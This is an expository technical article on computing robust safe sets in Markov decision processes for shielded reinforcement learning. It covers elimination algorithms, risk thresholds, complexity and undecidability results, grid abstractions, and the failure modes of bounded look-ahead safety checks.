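# Robust safe sets in large Markov decision processes: the cost of exact computation and the accuracy of bounded look-ahead

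## What a robust safe set is

A robust safe set is the set of situations from which an agent can stay safe forever, even when nobody knows exactly how its surroundings will respond to its actions. An agent inside the set always has some way of remaining there. Outside the set, no strategy guarantees safety, although an agent that has not yet failed may still avoid harm by luck. Control engineers have studied such sets for decades under the name of robust controlled invariant sets. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, mention air traffic management and motion planning among the uses of invariant sets and their probabilistic relatives. The idea has since spread to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and will eventually try something harmful if it explores freely.

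### Unsafe, irrecoverable and safe states

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution and a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. Those probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may use everything the agent has observed so far. A safety analysis can ignore the rewards, but it needs the transition model and a list of states to avoid.

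The designer supplies that list by labelling certain states unsafe, such as a robot lying on the floor or a car touching a pedestrian. An agent can be in a state without this label and still be unable to avoid an unsafe one. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of two cars approaching a person in the road. Neither car has hit anyone, but one is so close and so fast that it will hit the person even if it brakes at once, while the other still has room to slow down.

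Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. If it cannot swerve and a pedestrian is standing 24 metres ahead, a collision is already unavoidable. The car is in an irrecoverable state, which means that the state is not labelled unsafe, but every sequence of actions from it eventually leads to one that is. Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer to label only violations, which is sensible because anyone can recognise a collision, but identifying irrecoverable states requires already knowing how the system moves. They use "unsafe" for both kinds of state; here it refers only to labelled violations, to keep the two distinct.

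The driver usually does not know exactly how hard the car can brake. Suppose the road may be wet, so the brakes slow the car by between 5 and 8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is then between 25 and 40 metres. If the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the car can stop in time on a dry road but not on a wet one. This state is not strictly irrecoverable, because braking would work on a dry road, but a robust analysis leaves it out of the safe set as long as the road could be wet. The states outside a robust safe set therefore include unsafe states, irrecoverable states, and states from which no single policy avoids harm under every model still considered possible.

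### The uncertainty set

A robust MDP represents this kind of ignorance by replacing the single transition model with an uncertainty set, which contains the transition probabilities possible for a state and action given what is known. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) give a small example in which the probability of each uncertain move may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. They treat the model as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an opponent, called nature, then chooses the probabilities in the uncertainty set that are worst for the agent. Planning on one best estimate instead can lead to unsafe policies (*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, 2025).

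Most of the theory also assumes (s, a)-rectangularity, meaning that the uncertainty at one state-action pair is independent of the uncertainty at every other. Nature may then choose the worst case separately at each step. In practice, uncertainties at different states are often related. A road that is wet at the first metre is probably wet at the tenth, so an agent that tests its brakes early can learn whether the road is wet. Grand-Clément works through a case with two candidate models, where one action leads to the good state under one model and to the bad state under the other. The best policy without memory can only choose at random every time, while a policy with memory can use the result of its first attempt to identify the true model and choose correctly from then on.

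Treating such a linked uncertainty set as if it were rectangular discards that learning. For safety, this error is cautious, because it gives nature more freedom than it really has and so can only make the safe set too small. Assuming rectangularity also helps with computation, since without it even evaluating the worst case of one fixed policy may be NP-hard.

Worst-case reasoning can guarantee safety only if the uncertainty set contains the true model, and every guarantee in this field depends on some condition of this kind. Thomas and colleagues, for example, call a model that predicts a set of possible next states "calibrated" if that set always contains the true next state.

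### Finding the set by backward passes

The definition of a robust safe set speaks of "forever", which looks hard to check. A simple elimination procedure gets round the difficulty in a finite MDP. Let W₀ contain every state that the designer has not labelled unsafe. Then repeat the following pass:

Wₖ₊₁ is the set of states s in W₀ that have at least one action a such that every possible successor of s under a, in every admissible model, lies in Wₖ.

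The agent needs only one good action, but the same action must be good under all the models and for all the next states they allow. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses the same rule. It lists all possible outcomes of each state and action, and counts a state as safe if and only if some action is safe there. Any possible unsafe next state rules out an action, even if that state has a probability of one in a million.

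Each pass can only remove states, and there are finitely many, so eventually a pass removes nothing. For a rectangular uncertainty set, the remaining states form the robust safe set. Each of them has an action whose possible successors all remain too, so the agent can stay in the set forever by choosing such actions. If a state was removed at pass k, every action there has a possible successor that is unsafe or was removed earlier, so whatever the agent does, it may reach an unsafe state within k steps. Wₖ therefore contains exactly the states from which some policy is sure to avoid unsafe states for the next k steps. This is the h-step safe set with h = k, where the look-ahead horizon h is the number of future steps examined. The control literature calls the set computed by one pass a "robust backward reachable set", and Gao and colleagues prove that the passes terminate for their probabilistic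 version with finitely many states and actions.

A small example shows how the passes work. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a grid world in which a conveyor belt five squares long ends in acid to show what an agent misses when it looks only two squares ahead. A simpler version has one floor square, S, and five belt squares, B1 to B5. On S, the agent can stay indefinitely or step onto B1. Once it is on the belt, it moves from B1 to B2, B2 to B3, and so on until B5 tips it into the acid, whatever action it takes. Acid is the only unsafe state, and no transition is uncertain.

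| Pass | State removed | States remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | S, B1, B2, B3, B4, B5 |
| 1 | B5 | S, B1, B2, B3, B4 |
| 2 | B4 | S, B1, B2, B3 |
| 3 | B3 | S, B1, B2 |
| 4 | B2 | S, B1 |
| 5 | B1 | S |
| 6 | none | S |

The first pass removes B5 because its only successor is acid. Each later pass removes the square before the one just removed, so B1 is still in the set after four passes and leaves it on the fifth. S remains after every pass because staying put leads back to S. The robust safe set therefore contains only S, one of the six unlabelled states.

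The number of passes needed here equals the length of the belt. Thomas and colleagues generalize this by assuming that every irrecoverable state in the environment leads to an unsafe one within a fixed number of steps, whatever the agent does. That number is five for the belt, and for a car it depends on how long the car takes to stop.

Once the robust safe set is known, it is easy to use in a shield, a component that blocks an agent's action if it fails a safety test. The shield allows an action only if all its possible successors lie in the set. On square S, it permits staying and blocks the step onto B1. It can leave the rest of the agent's behaviour unchanged.

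### Allowing for some risk

Demanding that harm be impossible is often too much. If every action in every state carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a breakdown that counts as unsafe, the first pass empties the set, and the analysis has nothing useful to offer. The probabilistic version asks instead how likely harm is when the agent plays as well as it can and the transition probabilities are as bad as they can be. It assigns each state a number. V₀ is 1 on unsafe states and 0 on all others. After that, Vₖ stays at 1 on unsafe states, and on every other state

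Vₖ(s) = min over actions a, max over admissible P, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this same update. For a rectangular uncertainty set, Vₖ(s) is the worst-case probability of meeting an unsafe state within k steps under the policy that makes it smallest. The numbers never fall as k grows and never exceed 1, so they approach a limit V(s). A state belongs to the robust safe set at threshold θ if V(s) is at most θ. With θ = 0 and finitely many states this is the earlier definition again, because Vₖ(s) is zero exactly when s lies in Wₖ.

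Starting from zero matters because the limit is not the only function that satisfies the equation above with V on both sides. On the belt, V(S) must equal the smaller of V(S), for staying, and V(B1), for stepping on. Since V(B1) is 1, any value of V(S) from 0 to 1 satisfies this, including 1, which would mean that an agent standing still on S is certain to end in acid. The passes that start from zero converge to the smallest solution, the least fixed point, which is the true probability.

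In a variant of the belt example, suppose that on each belt square the agent can try to jump back to S, and that the jump succeeds with a probability known only to lie between 0.5 and 0.8. If the jump fails, the belt carries the agent one square on. In the worst case, the probability of success is 0.5 on every square, so V is 0.5 on B5, 0.25 on B4, 0.125 on B3, about 0.063 on B2 and about 0.031 on B1. At θ = 0.1, the robust safe set consists of S, B1 and B2. A designer who used the midpoint, 0.65, would compute a risk of about 0.043 for B3 and include B3 in the set, although its risk may be as high as 0.125.

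Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, define such a set for a single transition model. A state belongs to it exactly when some policy starting there keeps the agent safe with probability at least 1 − θ. This guarantee covers one whole run from one starting state, so it does not limit the total risk when a shield repeats the test at every step. In the variant, a shield that checks only whether the next state has V at most 0.1 will always allow the step from S to B1. If the jump succeeds half the time, an agent that keeps stepping on and jumping off runs a risk of about 3 per cent on each trip. After 22 trips it is more likely than not to have ended in the acid, even though the shield allowed every trip. A stricter rule, that every possible successor must belong to the set, would leave the agent on B2 without a permitted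 action. B2 belongs at θ = 0.1, but riding on and jumping can both end on B3, which does not.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by giving the shield a memory that stores a budget, the probability of violation the agent is still allowed. The shield allows an action only if the worst-case expected budget after the step is no greater than the budget before it. Gao and colleagues instead put a stronger condition on the set. From each of its states, some policy must keep the agent inside the set with the required probability. If the jump succeeds exactly half the time and the required probability is 0.9, only S meets this condition.

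### One state or the whole set

The passes compute the entire set at once, which requires visiting every state. This may be practical where a computer can list the states. In *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) report solving robust MDPs with a million states in under a minute. But many problems have far more states. The Atari games that Goodall and Belardinelli studied run on an emulator with 128 bytes of memory, which allows 2¹⁰²⁴ different settings. They judged these games much too large for exact verification, so they sampled possible futures from the agent's current position.

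A shield only has to check whether the few states that the next action might produce are in the robust safe set, so it does not need the whole list. Checking whether one state is in the set is called a membership query. It gives the same answer as the full computation but can take much less work, because a proof of membership may involve only a few states. A state is in the set if it belongs to a group of states that includes no unsafe state and in which every state has an action whose possible successors all stay in the group under every admissible model. For square S, the group is S alone, with the action of staying, however long the belt is.

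Showing that a state is outside the robust safe set can be just as local. From B1, the belt leads to acid in five steps. When there is a choice of actions, we must find, for every action, an admissible outcome that leads towards harm, but we can still ignore all the states that play no part in those outcomes.

A similar argument works with probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use what they call an inductive value function. It assigns each state a number between 0 and 1, and applying the update does not increase any of these numbers. Such a function is at least as large as V everywhere, so if it is at most θ at a state, that state is in the safe set, however crude the numbers are at other states. On the belt, one can give S the value 0 and every other state the value 1. The update leaves S at 0 because staying is available, which proves that S is in the set without any calculation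 about the belt.

Checking whether a state is in the robust safe set can still take a lot of computation in general. The system in the example can stay safe by standing still, which an aircraft in flight can't do. A proof that the aircraft can stay safe must follow it through a series of manoeuvres, under every gust the model allows, until each branch returns to a state the proof already covers. In the worst case, the smallest set of states within which the system can be kept includes nearly every safe state.

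## Why the exact set is costly, and when it can still be computed

### Models small enough to list

Computing a robust safe set is easy if the designer can list every state, every action and every possible next state. Every elimination pass except the last removes at least one state, so a model with |S| states needs at most |S| + 1 passes. With m possible transitions, the computation takes roughly |S| × m steps at worst.

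A queue makes this faster. For every state, the program keeps a count of the actions it has not yet ruled out. When it removes a state, it looks up which states and actions could lead there, rules out those actions, and lowers the counts. A state whose count reaches zero has no safe action left, so it joins the queue for removal. The program follows each transition backwards at most once, so the total work is proportional to m. On the conveyor belt from the earlier example, it follows six transitions, starting at the acid, working back through B5, B4, B3, B2 and B1, and ruling out stepping onto the belt from S. S remains safe because staying there is still allowed.

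Rectangular uncertainty adds very little to this computation. When harm must be impossible, the program only has to check whether some admissible model gives a transition a positive probability. A model with a million states, four actions per state and five possible outcomes per action has 20 million transitions, which a computer that handles 100 million a second can process in a fifth of a second.

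The version that tolerates some risk takes longer, because each update also has to find the worst-case probabilities. If each probability lies in a known interval, this can be done by sorting the outcomes from most to least dangerous. Every outcome first gets its minimum probability, and the remaining probability then goes to the most dangerous outcomes first, up to their maximum. Meggendorfer and colleagues' robust solver is fast enough to show that this too is practical.

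### How fast the list grows

Designers usually describe a real system with variables such as position, speed, fuel and temperature, and a state is one combination of their values. Ten variables with 100 values each give 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, states. A computer that processed a billion states a second would need about 3,200 years to visit each of them once. Storing one bit per state, to record whether it is in the set, would take 12.5 million terabytes.

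Faster hardware allows only a few more variables. A million such computers working in parallel would finish in about 28 hours, but three extra variables would bring the time back to 3,200 years. A coarser description helps much more. With 10 values per variable instead of 100, the model has 10¹⁰ states, which one computer can visit in ten seconds and record in 1.25 gigabytes. The result is less accurate, however, as the work on grids below shows. The Atari console mentioned earlier has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible memory settings, or about 10³⁰⁸. A game reaches only a small fraction of them, but nobody has a list of the ones it reaches.

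*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) gives this growth as the reason shields computed in advance have remained limited to small environments. The paper counts actions as well as states, since the number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of things an agent controls at once.

A large number of states does not prove that a problem is hard. For some models, a program can describe the safe set with a rule such as "speed below 30 and distance above 40" instead of storing 10²⁰ separate entries. To show that no such shortcut works for every model, we need an argument based on more than the number of states.

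### What the hardness results cover

If the input is a short set of rules that gives the next value of each variable, instead of a list of states, deciding whether a given state belongs to the robust safe set is EXPTIME-complete. This means that the problem can be solved in time exponential in the length of the input, and that it is as hard as any problem that can be solved in exponential time. The upper limit holds because a program can expand the rules into a list of states and run the queue.

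The lower bound follows from a theorem about alternating machines, which are theoretical computers whose steps include choices by two opposing players. The machine accepts its input if the first player can force it to. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) proved in *Alternation* that such machines, when limited to a polynomial amount of memory, solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. Such a machine can be turned into a safety problem by representing each memory cell as a variable of the MDP. The agent makes the first player's choices, and chance determines the opponent's. Chance can fill this role because safety requires that harm be impossible, so every possible outcome matters, however unlikely. A state is unsafe if the machine rejects in it, or if a counter shows that the machine has run for too long. The starting state is then in the safe set exactly when the machine accepts.

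This result concerns the robust safe set itself, and it holds even when there is only one transition model and the designer knows it perfectly. It doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, because some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time solution. But the result covers only the worst case. Every exact method takes more than polynomial time on some compactly described models, and a particular warehouse robot's model may or may not be one of them.

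Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved a similar result for the problem of reaching a goal with sufficient probability, again with a compact set of rules as input. Deciding whether a successful plan exists is EXPTIME-complete. If the plan may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough to solve it, but every known method still needs exponential time in the worst case.

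#### Linked uncertainty

A second difficulty can arise even in models with very few states. The queue relies on rectangularity, the assumption that transition probabilities can vary independently across states and actions. Suppose instead that the input lists a few complete transition models, one of which is true throughout, and the agent doesn't know which. Deciding whether some policy is safe under all of them is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found none.

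One can prove this by reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each satisfied by any of up to three variable settings. The problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. In the equivalent safety problem, the agent visits the variables one after another and chooses "true" or "false" at each. Each clause has its own transition model, under which a choice that satisfies the clause takes the agent to a permanently safe state and any other choice takes it to the next variable. If no choice satisfies the clause, the agent ends in an unsafe state. A policy that is safe under every model therefore gives an assignment that satisfies every clause, and vice versa.

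Memory does not help here. An agent that reaches the fourth variable has learned only that its first three choices did not satisfy the unknown clause, so it could do equally well by fixing its whole assignment in advance. Each model has only one state per variable and two more for the endings, so the hardness comes entirely from having to find one plan that works for all the models.

A formula with two variables shows what happens if the designer ignores the link. Its clauses are "x or y" and "not x or not y". Setting x to true and y to false satisfies both, so the starting state is safe. Under rectangularity, nature may use one clause's model at x and the other's at y. Whatever the agent chooses, nature can then send it from x to y and from y to the unsafe state. The fast method therefore rejects a safe state. Any error caused by assuming rectangularity is a false rejection like this one,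 which errs on the side of caution.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, study a related problem for agents exploring unfamiliar terrain. They call a policy safe if the agent keeps, with at least a chosen probability, the ability to return to where it began. This probability is averaged over a belief about which transition model is true. They prove that restricting an agent to such policies is NP-hard. The same construction shows how this hardness can arise if we replace the permanently safe state with "home" and let the agent believe that each clause's model is equally likely. Its chance of getting home is then the share of clauses that its choices satisfy, and finding the largest possible share is NP-hard. This problem differs from computing the robust safe set because the agent must be able to return, not merely avoid harm, and because safety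 is averaged over models instead of judged by the worst one.

#### Small sets and continuous systems

In *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022) study a different problem with a similar name. They start from a fixed policy and look for the smallest set of states that most of its runs never leave. Their examples include deciding where to install roadside sensors so that most car journeys stay within range. They prove that finding the smallest set with a given escape probability is NP-hard, even when the transition probabilities are known and each run lasts only two steps.

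The source of the hardness can be seen in a network of points and links, where each run picks a link at random and visits its two ends. A set of points contains a run only if it contains both ends of the link. No set of k points can contain more runs than one in which every point is linked to every other, and deciding whether a network has such a set of a given size is a well-known NP-hard problem. Cohen and colleagues avoid this difficulty with an algorithm that returns a set slightly more than twice as large as the smallest one, with slightly more than twice the permitted escape probability.

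The robust safe set avoids this difficulty because it is the largest set of its kind. If an agent can remain forever inside each of two sets of states, it can remain forever inside their union. The elimination procedure can therefore start with all the states and remove states one by one, without choosing between competing sets. There is no similar procedure for the smallest set.

For some kinds of continuous systems, no algorithm can always compute the exact set. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, like a thermostat that turns a heater on and off while the temperature drifts. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, note that reachability is undecidable for general hybrid systems, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every such system, whether it can reach a given state. The usual proof makes the system imitate a simple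 computer that stores whole numbers in counters. A continuous variable with the value 1/2ⁿ represents the number n, so halving it adds one and doubling it subtracts one. A program that could decide whether the system ever reaches a certain state could then decide whether the computer ever stops, which Turing showed no program can do in general.

This applies to robust safe sets in continuous spaces because, when the agent has only one action, a state is in the safe set exactly when the system cannot reach an unsafe state from there. The problem is decidable for finite MDPs, where the elimination always ends, and for many continuous systems with simpler dynamics.

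### What "forever" costs

Requiring safety over an endless future adds much less computation than having a large number of states does. When harm must be impossible, processing the queue already determines which states are safe for all time. When a risk threshold is used, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that linear programming finds the limiting probability V in polynomial time if the transition probabilities are known.

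A very long finite horizon can be even harder to plan for than an infinite one. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2019) proves that computing a policy with the highest expected payoff over n steps is EXPTIME-complete for an ordinary MDP with all its states listed and n written in binary. A horizon of a trillion takes only 40 binary digits, but the usual method needs a trillion passes. The best action may also change with the number of steps remaining, and the proof shows that these changes can encode an arbitrary computation of exponential length. The result concerns payoffs, not the safe set. If harm must be impossible, the h-step safe set stops changing once h reaches the number of states, |S|, so a horizon of a trillion takes no more computation than a horizon of |S|.

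#### When to stop counting

The infinite horizon becomes a problem when a program approximates V, as most do. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider linear programming too slow in practice and prefer value iteration, which updates its estimates repeatedly. The estimates start from zero and rise towards V, so a program that stops early underestimates the risk.

The error can be large. Imagine a state in which every action leads to an accident with probability 0.001 and otherwise leaves the agent in the same state. The agent is certain to have an accident eventually, so V is 1. After 100 updates, the computed risk is only about 0.095. Even if the program stops only when an update changes the answer by less than 0.0005, it stops after roughly 700 updates, when the computed risk is about 0.5.

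A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the risk. Interval iteration, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use in their experiments, computes a second sequence that starts from one and falls. The true risk always lies between the two sequences, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. The falling sequence can get stuck at a false solution, such as the value of 1 for square S of the conveyor belt. To fix this, one can first run the fast elimination and set the risk to zero on every state that survives it. From any other state, the agent must eventually have an accident or enter one of those zero-risk states, so the falling sequence converges to V. The result is an inductive upper bound, as described in the previous section, and a shield built on it is safe even if the program stops before the gap has closed.

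#### When the set is empty

A more serious problem is that the exact answer may be useless. If every step carries an unavoidable risk p, the agent's chance of surviving k steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. A robot that makes ten decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-million risk of an accident, makes 864,000 decisions a day. Its chance of avoiding an accident is about 42 per cent over the first day and about 0.2 per cent over a week. Over an infinite horizon an accident is certain, so V is 1 in every state and the safe set is empty for any threshold below 1.

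In a finite model with rectangular uncertainty, if the elimination removes every state, then no state is safe at any positive threshold, whether 10 per cent or 99 per cent. Whatever the agent does from any state, nature can give positive probability to a chain of at most |S| outcomes that ends in harm. Because the model is finite, this probability is always at least some q > 0. The agent therefore survives each block of |S| steps with probability at most 1 − q, and its chance of survival tends to zero as the number of blocks grows. A positive threshold is useful only to an agent that has some permanent refuge, like square S, and may have to take a risk on the way there.

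Designers can supply such a refuge, for instance by letting the robot switch itself off and counting that as safe forever. Otherwise they have to limit how long the guarantee lasts. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, limit it because they find absolute guarantees often too restrictive for systems with random behaviour. They apply Gao and colleagues' condition, that some policy keeps the agent inside the set with the required probability, to a limited number of steps, N. The agent is then likely to be in the set after N steps, and can start again. But the risk grows with each repetition, so a 99 per cent guarantee for 100 steps, applied 100 times in a row, guarantees only about 37 per cent over 10,000 steps.

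### Exact answers on smaller models

The state space is therefore the main obstacle, and most practical work tries to shrink it before computing anything.

#### Leaving out what does not matter

Much of what a model describes doesn't affect safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on a version of Pacman in which the agent collects coins on a 15 by 19 grid while avoiding one ghost. A full state records which coins remain. With coins on just 100 squares, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns of coins for every arrangement of agent and ghost. Coins don't affect whether the ghost catches the agent, so the safety calculation leaves them out. That leaves a little over 100,000 states, which record where the agent and the ghost are and which way they face.

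This was the largest of their models; the others had between 81 and 900 states. The shield kept the risk within the chosen limit both during and after training, and the shielded agents outperformed two established constrained-learning methods in every environment. Shielded learning was slow in a grid world where the direct route ran too close to lava and the agent had to find a longer one. The paper's main text gives no running time for the risk calculation, but existing solvers can easily handle 100,000 states. The heavier requirement is that the designer must supply the exact probability of every event that matters for safety, although nothing about rewards.

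In their later work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a shield computed on such a reduced model remains safe on the full model, even one with infinitely many states, provided the reduced model allows for everything the full model can do. The shield may still be stricter than necessary. Their proof that it permits nearly optimal behaviour assumes that each history in the reduced model corresponds to only one history in the full model. Coins that vanish when the agent walks over them satisfy this assumption, because the agent's path determines which coins are left. If coins reappeared at random, the shield would still be safe, but it might rule out some safe policies. Könighofer and colleagues warn more generally that abstractions can make a shield so restrictive that the agent never finds its best policy.

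Leaving out a variable that matters is more dangerous, and the consequences depend on what the reduced model assumes about it. Suppose a model of a braking car omits whether the road is wet. If the reduced model allows for both possibilities, the car will sometimes brake earlier than it needs to. If it assumes a dry road, the shield will admit states from which the car can't stop in time on a wet one.

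#### Dividing a continuous space into cells

Brorholt and colleagues divide the state space of a continuous system into a grid and treat each cell as one state of a finite model. A cell is safe if it contains no unsafe point and has some action that leads only to safe cells from every point in the cell. Their software, Uppaal Coshy, finds these cells with the same kind of elimination as before. It considers only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are.

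Their main example is a ball that a player must keep bouncing. Every tenth of a second the player decides whether to hit the ball, but a hit only works when the ball is at least four metres up. The ball loses a random part of its speed at each bounce, and the state is unsafe if the ball has stopped. The grid has 1,300 divisions for velocity, 550 for height and two for whether the ball has stopped, which makes 1.43 million cells. The table gives their results for this model and three others. The others are a random walk, which is a race against a deadline, a boost converter, which is a circuit that raises a voltage, and a water tank, which must neither overflow nor run dry.

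| Model | Cells | Simulations per sampled point and action | Time to compute | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 168 | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 24 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 20 | 82 seconds | 60 |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 20 | 1,430 seconds | 571 |
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 1 | 218 seconds | 2,972 |

The boost converter had less than a tenth as many cells as the bouncing ball but took more than six times as long, because its behaviour is much more random and each sampled point needed 20 simulations instead of one. The last column gives the number of rectangular regions left after a second program merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions. The large reduction supports the idea that safe sets often have a short description. But the software still has to work through every cell before the merging can start.

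A grid loses accuracy because it records which cell the system is in but not where in that cell. Suppose a tank loses 0.1 litres in each of five steps and regains 0.5 litres in the sixth, so its level never varies by more than half a litre. If the level is divided into cells one litre wide, a loss of 0.1 litres may carry it from the bottom of one cell to the top of the cell below. Since its position within the new cell is not recorded, the next loss may appear to carry it down another cell. In the grid model, five losses can therefore lower the level by five cells, and the refill may raise it by none. The tank then appears able to run dry from any starting level, so the computed safe set is empty. With cells 0.1 litres wide, each loss lowers the level by exactly one cell and the error disappears.

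Brorholt and colleagues report the same effect for the bouncing ball, where too coarse a grid can leave no safe cells. Changing the variables can help more than refining the grid. When they described the ball by its mechanical energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity, 1,300 cells were enough and the calculation took five seconds instead of 218. A ball in free flight keeps the same energy, so it cannot appear to slip from one energy level to the next as the tank did. However, choosing energy as a variable requires some knowledge of the physics.

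Coshy cannot compute exactly which grid cells can follow which, because the question is undecidable for general hybrid systems. Instead, it simulates the system from a number of points in each cell and records where they end up. If the transitions were exact, a shield for the grid would also be valid for the real system, and its only errors would be false rejections. But if the simulations miss a rare outcome, Coshy may treat a dangerous cell as safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore check the finished shield by further simulation. For the bouncing ball, none of 10,000 two-minute runs failed, which puts the chance of failure per run below about 0.05 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. This is good evidence about two-minute runs from the usual starting conditions, but it does not prove that every state in the set is safe.

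The method needs a simulator, limits for each variable and a suitable grid. In the bouncing-ball example, a very fast ball can exceed the limits and leave the grid, so the designer must decide whether to count that as safe. Counting it as unsafe produces a stricter shield, which forbids hitting a ball that is already moving too fast. Adding variables increases both the number of cells and the number of points sampled in each cell. With three points per variable, each cell has nine points in a two-dimensional grid and 59,049 in a ten-dimensional one.

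#### Assuming a simple form for the transitions

Hashimoto and colleagues assume a linear MDP, in which a fixed list of d features describes each state and action, and the probability of any event at the next step is a weighted sum of those features. The designer knows the features but does not need to know the weights or the transition probabilities. The probability of remaining safe for the rest of the horizon is then also a weighted sum of the features, so the program can estimate d weights at each step instead of a separate probability for every pair of states.

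The calculation works backwards from step N. At each step, it fits the weights to recorded transitions and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for states and actions unlike those in the data. In continuous spaces, it uses a grid and subtracts another margin for the distance between a state and its nearest grid point. Every estimate is therefore probably too low, and the resulting set probably lies inside the true one. A search for a large safe set tends to pick sets that look safe by chance, so Hashimoto and colleagues certify the result with data not used in the search.

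They tested the method on a version of MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car must keep its position and speed within fixed limits. The grid had 6,000 points (200 positions by 30 speeds), with 108 features. The paper's main text reports no computing time. Two kinds of learning agent were each trained 30 times with the shield and 30 times without it. For each agent, all 30 shielded runs were free of violations, compared with only 9 of the 30 unshielded runs. With the shield, the number of runs in which the car reached its goal rose from 23 to 28 for one agent but fell from 23 to 20 for the other, possibly because the shield kept the car from building up enough speed.

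These results show that the shield worked on this problem, but the theory does not explain why. MountainCar is not a linear MDP with 108 features. Its motion is deterministic, and a deterministic system of that form could have at most 108 different next states, whereas the car has infinitely many. Hashimoto and colleagues say that they use the linear form as a practical compromise and do not claim that real systems have it. The margin for the grid is also too large to be useful here. Their formula multiplies the number of features, the steepest rate at which any feature changes, and the distance to the nearest grid point. With the features scaled as the theorem requires, the margin is at least 11. Because a probability is at most 1, subtracting this margin always gives a negative number, so the theorem cannot certify any state on this grid. The researchers instead used a margin that they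 tuned, which they keep separate from the confidence levels in their proofs.

The method also needs an initial safe set, and it still has the problem of growing grids. Three such cars that had to avoid one another would need a joint grid of 6,000³ points, or about 200 billion. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest computing certificates for small subsystems and combining them.

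## What a bounded look-ahead proves and what it misses

When a problem is too large to list, divide into a grid or split into small parts, a shield can still look h steps ahead from the agent's current state and check whether some policy avoids unsafe states for that long under every admissible model. It must then use this h-step result to decide whether the agent can stay safe for the whole future.

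### Errors in only one direction

Any policy that avoids unsafe states forever also avoids them for the next h steps, so every state in the robust safe set is in the h-step safe set too. Similarly, a policy that is safe for h + 1 steps is safe for h steps, so the sets can only shrink as the horizon grows:

W₀ ⊇ W₁ ⊇ W₂ ⊇ … ⊇ robust safe set

With a correct model, a plain look-ahead therefore never rejects a state that belongs to the robust safe set. It can make false acceptances, because it checks only that the agent can stay safe for h steps, and harm may be unavoidable after that. The same is true when the designer tolerates risk up to a threshold θ. Because Vₕ never falls as h grows, a state with Vₕ(s) above θ is certainly outside the set. A state with Vₕ(s) below θ may still be outside it, since Vₕ doesn't include risk beyond the horizon.

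On the conveyor belt from the earlier example, the first transition takes the agent from S onto B1. The belt carries it to B5 on the fifth transition and into the acid on the sixth. Stepping onto the belt therefore passes every test of five transitions or fewer and fails a test of six. A shield with a five-transition test lets the agent step on and detects the acid only when it tests again from B1, one transition after the agent's last chance to stay safe.

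Repeating the test at every step does not fix this, because an agent can pass the test now and have no action that will let it pass at the next step. For example, B1 is in the 4-step safe set, but its only successor, B2, is not.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show the same failure with only three states. They study systems that let an untrusted controller steer a vehicle or aircraft and switch to a trusted safety controller when there is danger. In the first state, the safety controller keeps the system where it is, while the untrusted controller moves it to the second. From there, both controllers lead to the third state, which is unsafe. A rule that checks only whether the next state is unsafe will allow the move to the second state, and the safety controller then takes over too late. A longer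 look-ahead avoids this mistake, but it fails again if enough states are added between the second and the third.

Miller and colleagues note that engineers have used forward simulation in this way to avoid mid-air collisions. In their own vehicle and aircraft simulations, they found scenarios where such rules violated safety. These rules usually simulate only the untrusted controller, so they can also hand over control too early. Suppose the untrusted controller would hit a wall in ten seconds and the safety controller needs three seconds to stop. A ten-second simulation ends in a crash, so the rule hands over at once, although the untrusted controller could have continued safely for several more seconds.

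### When the horizon is long enough

A plain look-ahead, like the elimination passes, becomes exact once another step removes no states. In a finite model, this happens after at most |S| steps.

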